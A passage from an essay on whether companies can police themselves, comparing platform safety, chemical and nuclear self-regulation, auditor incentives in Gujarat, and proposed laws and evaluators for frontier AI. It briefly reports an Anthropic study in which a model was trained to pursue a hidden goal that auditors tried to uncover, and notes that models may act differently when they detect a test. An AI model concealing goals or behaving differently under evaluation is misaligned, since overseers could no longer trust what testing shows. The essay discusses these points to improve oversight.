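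MLex (2026) reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion. The remaining $5 billion or so depends on other platforms. Meta says YouTube and TikTok would have to adopt similar measures and together pay a matching sum (Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). California says the daily limit will fall to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms, but the Daily Journal reports that it will fall after five years.

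The full $17.1 billion comes to $1.7 billion a year, or about 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The limits on use may cost the company more, since it earns money from the time people spend on its apps. Teenagers who get used to using another app at night might also keep using it as adults.

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement ended the trial before the jury could decide whether they were true. A company may settle a case it expects to win, because a trial is expensive and its outcome is uncertain. Meta had told the court that penalties could theoretically reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that very unlikely. Even a 2% chance of losing that much would be an expected loss of $28 billion.

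The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, approved the agreement the day she received it. She worried about teenagers finding ways around the controls and about those whose parents can't or won't supervise them. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), individuals and school districts can still sue, and the next federal trial is due in February 2027.

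Meta had previously introduced more than 30 tools for teenagers and their families. In September 2025 Béjar, academic researchers and child-safety groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers. They judged that eight worked as advertised, nine worked with limitations and 30 were ineffective or no longer available. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. The testers included campaigners with strong views on Meta, but anyone with a test account could repeat much of the testing.

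Some of the new requirements may not help much either. When Instagram tested hiding like counts, its researchers saw no change in overall well-being, according to documents that Frances Haugen leaked. Time limits and night-time blocks are more promising because they directly reduce use and most people leave default settings alone.

Meta could have introduced all these measures without a lawsuit. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, gave Fortune (2026) a reason for wanting rivals to join: "Because teens move fluidly across dozens of apps, we need an industry-wide solution." If a two-hour limit on Instagram mainly sends teenagers to TikTok, Meta loses money and the teenagers gain little sleep. His point is fair, but it also implies that no platform could have solved the problem alone.

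### Staff cuts and looser rules

Voluntary safety work is also vulnerable to changes of owner, budget and government. Twitter cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% between Elon Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022 and May 2023, according to figures Australia's online safety regulator obtained from it. The number of engineers working on safety fell from 279 to 55. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes repeated rounds of layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft as well.

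Staff numbers don't measure safety. Some staff cuts may have removed waste, since a platform can replace reviewers with better software. Changes to the rules are easier to interpret. In January 2025, Meta ended its US fact-checking and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. For example, users could now call gay or transgender people mentally ill. Meta also stopped using automated systems to look for less serious violations and relied on users to report them.

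After the changes, Meta reported that mistaken removals in the US fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, or roughly 2.5 million more views per 10 billion. The prevalence of bullying and harassment also rose slightly. Meta considered this a good tradeoff, and people who value open debate might agree. But the figures can't show the effect of the new hate speech rules, because posts that Meta now allows no longer count as violations.

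Platformer, like O'Grady and Scott Morton, thinks that Meta was trying to please President Trump. The article also describes little resistance from inside. It reports that no leader in trust and safety objected publicly in more than half a year, and that staff said they feared for their jobs or their physical safety.

Many of them also said that their daily work had hardly changed, because new laws had made companies pay more attention to child safety. Legally required work therefore seems to have held up better than work that depended on executives' goodwill. Even searches for child abuse images could be cut back, because they are voluntary in the US. In June 2025 NBC found hundreds of posts an hour on X (formerly Twitter) advertising such material. X had stopped using an outside company's detection technology and said it would rely on its own.

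### Hate speech at X after 2022

Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter is the closest thing to an experiment in cutting a large safety team. In a 2025 paper in *PLOS ONE*, Daniel Hickey and colleagues searched English-language posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023 for slurs and used software to exclude posts that weren't hostile. The weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before it, and stayed high until at least May 2023. The researchers also found no fall in activity by fake accounts, which Musk had promised to remove.

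The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, used software to identify antisemitic posts in English on Twitter. The weekly average rose from 6,204 before Elon Musk's takeover of the company to 12,762 in the following months.

X has argued that the number of views matters more than the number of posts, and Musk said soon after the takeover that views of hate speech had fallen. A platform can reduce views by showing hateful posts to fewer people. Hickey's team found that hateful posts were attracting more likes than before, which would be surprising if far fewer people were seeing them. Neither research group had access to X's full data on views.

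Besides cutting staff, Musk restored banned accounts, rewrote the rules and sold verification badges, while some users left and others arrived. Hickey and colleagues say they can't attribute the rise to any particular policy, so the staff cuts could have caused most of it or very little.

X also expanded one measure that works, Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to misleading posts. A note appears when people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 46%. Because many notes arrived after a post had already spread, reposts over a post's whole life fell by only about 12%.

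### The missing comparison

A rise or fall in the number of victims doesn't prove whether self-governance worked, because nobody can observe the same platform without its safety team. Suppose that scammers and abusers make 1,000 attempts a day and the team stops 80%, so 200 succeed. A few years later they make 3,000 attempts a day and the team stops 90%, so 300 succeed. Harm to users has risen 50% even though the team stops a larger share of attempts, and without the team all 3,000 would have succeeded.

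Platforms can test whether a safety measure works by giving it to some users at random. Matthew Katsaros and colleagues did this at Twitter with a prompt to reconsider replies that looked offensive. Users who could receive the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive messages than those who couldn't.

Without a randomised test, researchers can compare similar posts that a platform treated differently. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied 412 million Facebook comments, which software scored for how likely they were to break the rules. Facebook automatically hid or deleted comments above a certain score. Comments just above that score are almost identical to those just below it, so removal probably explains any later differences between the conversations. In threads of up to 20 comments, removal led to less rule-breaking afterwards, including by other people. The researchers found no clear effect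 in longer threads.

Sudden bans also help. After Reddit closed two hateful forums in 2015, Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that many of their members left the site, while those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. But when Reddit restricted a large pro-Trump forum, its members set up their own site, which was smaller and, by some measures, more toxic. A ban can therefore make a platform safer but reduce harm across the internet by less than the platform's own figures suggest.

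These studies show that some measures worked against some kinds of abuse. None tests the overall effect of a safety team, and companies decide which experiments to run and publish.

### Measuring harm to teenagers

The comparison is harder still for teenagers' mental health, because researchers disagree about how much damage social media does. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found, using surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents, that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge, two psychologists who think the harm is severe, respond that this figure combines social media with television and girls with boys. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. In 2026 a Meta safety executive told a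 Tennessee jury that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but had seen evidence only of "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*.

Facebook opened to different American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, which created a natural experiment. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that didn't have it yet. Its arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. This is good evidence that a social network can cause harm. However, the students were adults using a much simpler site, so the size of the effect on a 14-year-old today could be quite different.

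A small average effect can also hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose an app makes 2% of its teenage users worse off by a full standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is only 0.02 standard deviations, and an experiment would need nearly 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Among 20 million teenagers, 400,000 would be much worse off. Kaley could be one of them, so the Los Angeles verdict and the small averages can both be right.

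The settlement may provide better evidence. The default time limits end when a user turns 18, so researchers could compare the sleep and mood of people just under and just over 18. Other things change at that age, such as finishing school, but researchers could check for those effects using data from the years before the limits began. They would need Meta's data on who used its apps and for how long, and some measure of time spent on TikTok and YouTube.

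## Whether outside audits, liability and regulation correct the conflict

Under the Meta settlement, an independent auditor checks the company's safeguards for teenagers, and the White House Accord asks AI labs to use outside auditors too. An outsider loses no revenue when a safety measure is expensive, and one with legal powers can demand evidence and punish a company that doesn't comply. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a conflict of interest, because it needs customers. Other industries have tried several ways to avoid this problem, and researchers have measured some of the results.

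### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the following years the American public came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and in 1989 its trade association required every member to adopt Responsible Care, a programme with ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing pollution but didn't specify by how much, and each company assessed its own progress. The association could expel members that ignored the codes but had never done so.

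King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested the programme using the emissions reports that US law requires. It covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. The companies that joined were already dirtier than their peers. They then improved more slowly than non-members in one analysis and no faster in a stricter one. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts that had little to do with the programme.

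Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants appear to have had fewer accidents than similar plants owned by non-members, though estimates of the difference range from less than one to about three per 100 plants a year. Sharing good practice may work best where companies already have a financial reason to prevent harm, since an explosion wrecks the company's own plant while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

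From 2005 the programme required members to hire outside auditors to certify them. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic looked at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either. Both analyses could have missed small benefits, but outside auditing clearly did not greatly improve the programme's results.

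### Privacy seals

Certification can even attract untrustworthy companies. In the 2000s, websites paid a company called TRUSTe for a seal showing that they met its privacy standards. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Among the more than 500,000 popular sites in Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spam and spyware, rated 5.4% of TRUSTe's sites untrustworthy, compared with about 2.5% of the rest. Dubious sites gain more from a seal than well-known shops do, so they have more reason to seek one when the standards are lax.

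TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that all the others had to make changes before they got the seal. It could also have said that a site can follow its own privacy policy and still send spam, and that Edelman advised SiteAdvisor. But in 2014 TRUSTe settled a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual re-checks it had promised. A rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter standards, and its sites did better in Edelman's data.

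### Nuclear inspectors with a regulator behind them

People who defend self-governance most often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which wanted oil companies to learn from INPO, described how it worked around 2010:

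1. Every two years, about 20 inspectors visited each nuclear site. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection.
2. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and a week or two writing and reviewing the report.
3. INPO graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.
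4. Once a year the chief executives of all 26 companies met in a private room, where INPO's president told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

The chair of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told Camacho that this process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

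INPO had several advantages over Responsible Care and TRUSTe. It reviewed plants' performance as well as their paperwork. Most importantly, it told the NRC about serious problems, and the NRC could close a plant. Poor grades also raised insurance costs, according to slides by INPO's former chief executive Ellis and the industry executive Wallace. The commentator Devanney adds that nuclear operators in effect insure one another. Under a US law, the owner of each reactor can owe more than $150 million for an accident at another company's plant. A company with four reactors could therefore owe at least $600 million for such an accident, whereas AI labs have no similar shared liability.

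American electricity companies also had little reason to keep secrets from each other, because most sold power in separate areas at regulated prices. AI labs are rivals, and one would be very unlikely to let another's engineers spend two weeks studying its newest model.

Nobody can say exactly how much INPO contributed to the industry's safety record, because every operator joined and the NRC tightened its own rules at the same time. In 2002, after two decades of INPO inspections, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining.

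INPO's secrecy can also limit what the public learns about safety problems. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress' auditors, found no evidence that the NRC replaced its own inspections with INPO's work. But about 12 times in two years, the NRC did not issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

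The model is also under strain. Camacho reports that only one of nine start-ups in a federal programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. The NRC plans to reduce inspections, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. If the NRC relies more on INPO while new companies stay outside it, oversight by both will weaken.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

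Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to do one properly. Some auditors evidently weren't taking the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories over two years. They chose about half the factories at random and changed four things:

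1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
2. A central pool paid every auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

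The researchers also secretly re-checked some factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under that system falsely showed a factory within the limit, often just below it.

The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly where the factory didn't choose or pay them. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest factories improved most.

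Re-checking 20% of audits will usually catch an auditor who lies routinely. If an auditor fakes the results at 15 factories and each has a 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that none is re-checked is under 4%.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. The reform also depended on factories fearing the regulator, which had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. If the regulator had never punished anyone, more honest reports might have changed nothing.

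### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

A third-party evaluator of AI models can face the same incentives. Suppose a lab pays an evaluator $2 million a year, and the evaluator has a 90% chance of keeping the contract after a favourable report but only a 40% chance after a critical one. A critical report then lowers its expected revenue by $1 million. If a misleading report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would lose the evaluator $10 million in business, the expected penalty is $500,000, which is less than the revenue it would expect to lose by being honest. Re-checks that raised the chance of exposure to 20% would raise the expected penalty to $2 million, and assigning evaluators to labs at random would remove the $1 million reward for leniency.

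Some AI evaluators are not paid by labs for their evaluations but still depend on them for access. METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face breach, says it takes no payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. The British government funds the country's AI Security Institute. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers could not know what a report less agreeable to OpenAI would have looked like.

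An evaluator's access to a model strongly affects what they can find. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires labs that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models. Labs are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR, has published minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, ranks audits on four levels,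 from a brief check with limited access to an audit reliable enough to support an international treaty.

Financial auditors follow stricter rules about money, and the EU's Digital Services Act applies similar rules to the auditors of large platforms. A platform's auditor can't have sold it other services in the year before the audit, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

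| Auditor or evaluator | Who chooses it? | Who pays? | Why does it get access? | Who sees the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat, old system** | The factory | The factory | The law | The regulator |
| **Gujarat, new system** | A lottery | A central pool | The law | The regulator |
| **INPO** | The industry | All members | Membership | Chief executives, and the regulator if a problem is serious |
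| **EU platform auditors** | The platform | The platform | The law | The public, with redactions |
| **EU code evaluators** | The lab | Usually the lab | The code | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary at most |
| **METR** | The lab and METR agree | Donors | The lab's permission | Depends on the agreement |

Europe's audit rules for platforms closely resemble Gujarat's old system, which also had qualifications, a limit on repeat audits and penalties for lying, although Europe's limit is ten years rather than three. The comparison is a little unfair, since large accounting firms have reputations to protect and the first European reports, published in late 2024, recorded breaches as well as passes. But nobody has re-checked a random sample of those audits, so their accuracy is unknown.

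Regulators can't measure how dangerous an AI model is with an instrument, as they can with pollution. Competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A regulator could still check the evaluators by giving them a model with a known hidden flaw, as Anthropic did, and seeing who reports it.

### What platform laws require

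Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must each year assess the serious risks their service creates, reduce them and pay for an audit. They must also have a head of compliance who is independent of their operating departments, reports directly to the top management body and can't be dismissed without its approval. This protects the head of compliance from retaliation by product managers, but not by the board.

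The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. Its quickest success came in 2024, after TikTok, without first assessing the risks, launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the scheme within days of the Commission threatening to suspend it, and made the withdrawal permanent that August.

Fines have taken longer. The European Commission issued its first under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, two years after opening the case. It fined X €120 million for misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising database and obstructing researchers. The US government condemned the fine and, later that month, barred the former commissioner who had championed the law from entering the country. European officials who fine American platforms now have to consider trade and diplomacy as well as the evidence.

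Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content and of harm to children. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue and prosecute senior managers in certain cases. It can also appoint an expert to investigate a platform and make the platform pay, which is closer to the Gujarat reform than the EU's audits are. But most of its early fines were for pornography sites and small forums. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan had sued Ofcom in an American court that August.

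How a fine compares with the profit from breaking the rule matters more than its size. When Taiwan's fines for scam adverts threatened to exceed Meta's entire profit there, Meta complied quickly.

### Laws for frontier AI

European law has required developers of the most powerful AI models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. One way to comply is to follow the code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign.

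California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about. They must say how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any.

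SB 53 makes a lab's promises enforceable without setting a minimum standard for them. A lab that breaks its own framework can face a fine, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives labs a reason to promise less. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

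SB 53 got an early test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before SB 53, the group could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise, but now it could also accuse the company of breaking the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives labs 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. Illinois has passed a law too. In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have proposed a broad frontier safety bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which came out of months of negotiation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Obernolte had long wanted a federal law that would override the states' AI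 laws. Such a law would make the public safer only if its rules were stricter than the state rules it replaced.

### Whom an employee can tell

These laws all depend on someone, usually an employee, noticing when a company hides something. American whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, but many dangerous practices are legal. Frances Haugen got around this by complaining to the Securities and Exchange Commission that Facebook had misled its investors.

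SB 53 goes further for AI by barring developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. The largest labs must also run an anonymous reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

The protection has large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so it may not have covered Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at Anthropic. It applies when an employee reports concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company, but it doesn't mention journalists or outside evaluators. If OpenAI dismissed the three researchers in October 2026 because they talked to METR and other safety groups, as two of them suggest, this part of the law would do little to help them.

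In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and employees can report breaches to the AI Office through an anonymous online tool. An employee in San Francisco can use the tool, but European law may not protect her from being fired.

A right to sue also comes with delay and risk. The employee in the earlier example expected to lose $60,000 by speaking to an evaluator. If the law gave her a 50% chance of recovering 80% of her losses, her expected loss would still be $36,000.

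### What lawsuits have changed

People can sue a company even when regulators lack the staff or courage to act, and lawsuits have already helped change some products. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while several families were suing it. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company. Both companies also faced bad publicity and questions from regulators, so the lawsuits weren't the only cause.

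A new EU directive extends product liability to software, including AI, and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. Member states must put it into effect by 9 December 2026. If a company refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court will presume that its product was defective. This reduces the benefit of hiding research, but a company can still avoid having anything to disclose by not doing the research.

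In these cases, a court can identify the victims and the companies can pay the sums involved. Liability works less well for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, so the case for checking models before release is strongest for that kind of harm.

### Amodei's proposals

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that laws requiring transparency were no longer enough and that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework at the same time and admitted that it was more confident about some parts than others.

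Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added to this in November. He proposed that the law should:

- require labs to assess the risks of their models
- require outside testing
- place evaluators inside the labs
- let the government block risky training
- make a lab wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next one

According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the wait to itself. If a lab produced a much stronger model every 120 days and couldn't start on the next one during the wait, this voluntary version would lengthen each cycle by about 12%, and the 90-day legal version would lengthen it by 75%. Amodei wants the legal version to apply to Anthropic's competitors as well.

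Evaluators inside labs could resemble the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at nuclear plants but answer to the government. The NRC gets most of its budget from mandatory fees on operators, an arrangement similar to Gujarat's central pool. If labs chose and paid their evaluators, the system would be closer to Gujarat's old one.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Their chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress.

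### Capture, skill and paperwork

Critics of Amodei's plans think Anthropic is trying to write its own rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow. A wait of 60 to 90 days would also be easier for the leading lab to accept than for one trying to catch up. This is a good reason for legislators to get advice from people who don't work for labs, but not to reject the measures, since a rule can suit Anthropic and still protect the public.

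The vague parts of a company's proposals can reveal more than its requests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined the governance plan that OpenAI published in June and found that it explained how federal law should override state law much more fully than how to measure dangerous abilities or who should assess them. A law based on the plan would remove the states' rules immediately and leave the replacement for later.

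Regulatory capture has also been a problem in aviation, Amodei's preferred model. Before the two 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft on its behalf, partly because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. AI regulators will also be tempted to delegate to the labs, which can pay experts several times a government salary. INPO gets expertise by borrowing inspectors from the industry, but nobody may inspect their own employer. A government could do the same with AI researchers if the researchers gave up their shares and did not inspect their old employers' models.

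Weak regulators can be better than none. From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended it in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

Companies may still produce documents instead of improving safety, which is roughly what happened with Responsible Care. Its codes specified what companies should do rather than what they should achieve. Laws that require a risk assessment have the same weakness, because a company can write a thorough assessment and change nothing. Regulators can reduce this problem by setting targets for results, such as the share of adverts that are scams or the share of planted attacks that a lab's monitoring catches, and measuring those results independently. Companies will then try to influence the measurements, as Meta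 did in Japan when it cleaned up the searches that regulators used. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King advises combining impartial checks with a credible threat of punishment.

### Antitrust limits on slowing down together

If labs race because each fears the others, the obvious remedy is an agreement to slow down. In September 2026, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged labs to negotiate a joint "pacing framework" that third parties could verify. American antitrust law may prevent this, because it prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn some of these agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output.

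Good intentions do not excuse an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court said this amounted to arguing that competition itself was unreasonable, and that only Congress could make such an exception.

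The earlier example of two racing labs shows why courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors. An agreement to be careful would remove the risk of disaster, but it would also raise the labs' combined expected profit by $19 billion, so a judge could not assume that they had agreed for the public's sake. Customers would wait longer for better models, and the labs might be tempted to discuss prices when they met.

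Antitrust law generally lets labs share information about dangers, develop common tests and pay into a fund for independent evaluators, as long as they don't use these arrangements to restrict competition. An industry association takes a greater legal risk when it punishes members for breaking a common rule. King and Lenox give this as one reason the chemical industry's association had so little power over its members.

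Labs may also lobby together for a law that slows them all down. If Congress passed one, they would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other, and a lab that broke it would face a regulator instead of its competitors' disapproval. Congress could also let labs agree to slow down under supervision. It has allowed supervised agreements for emergencies. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used the Defense Production Act to let competing medical suppliers coordinate deliveries, with officials at their meetings.
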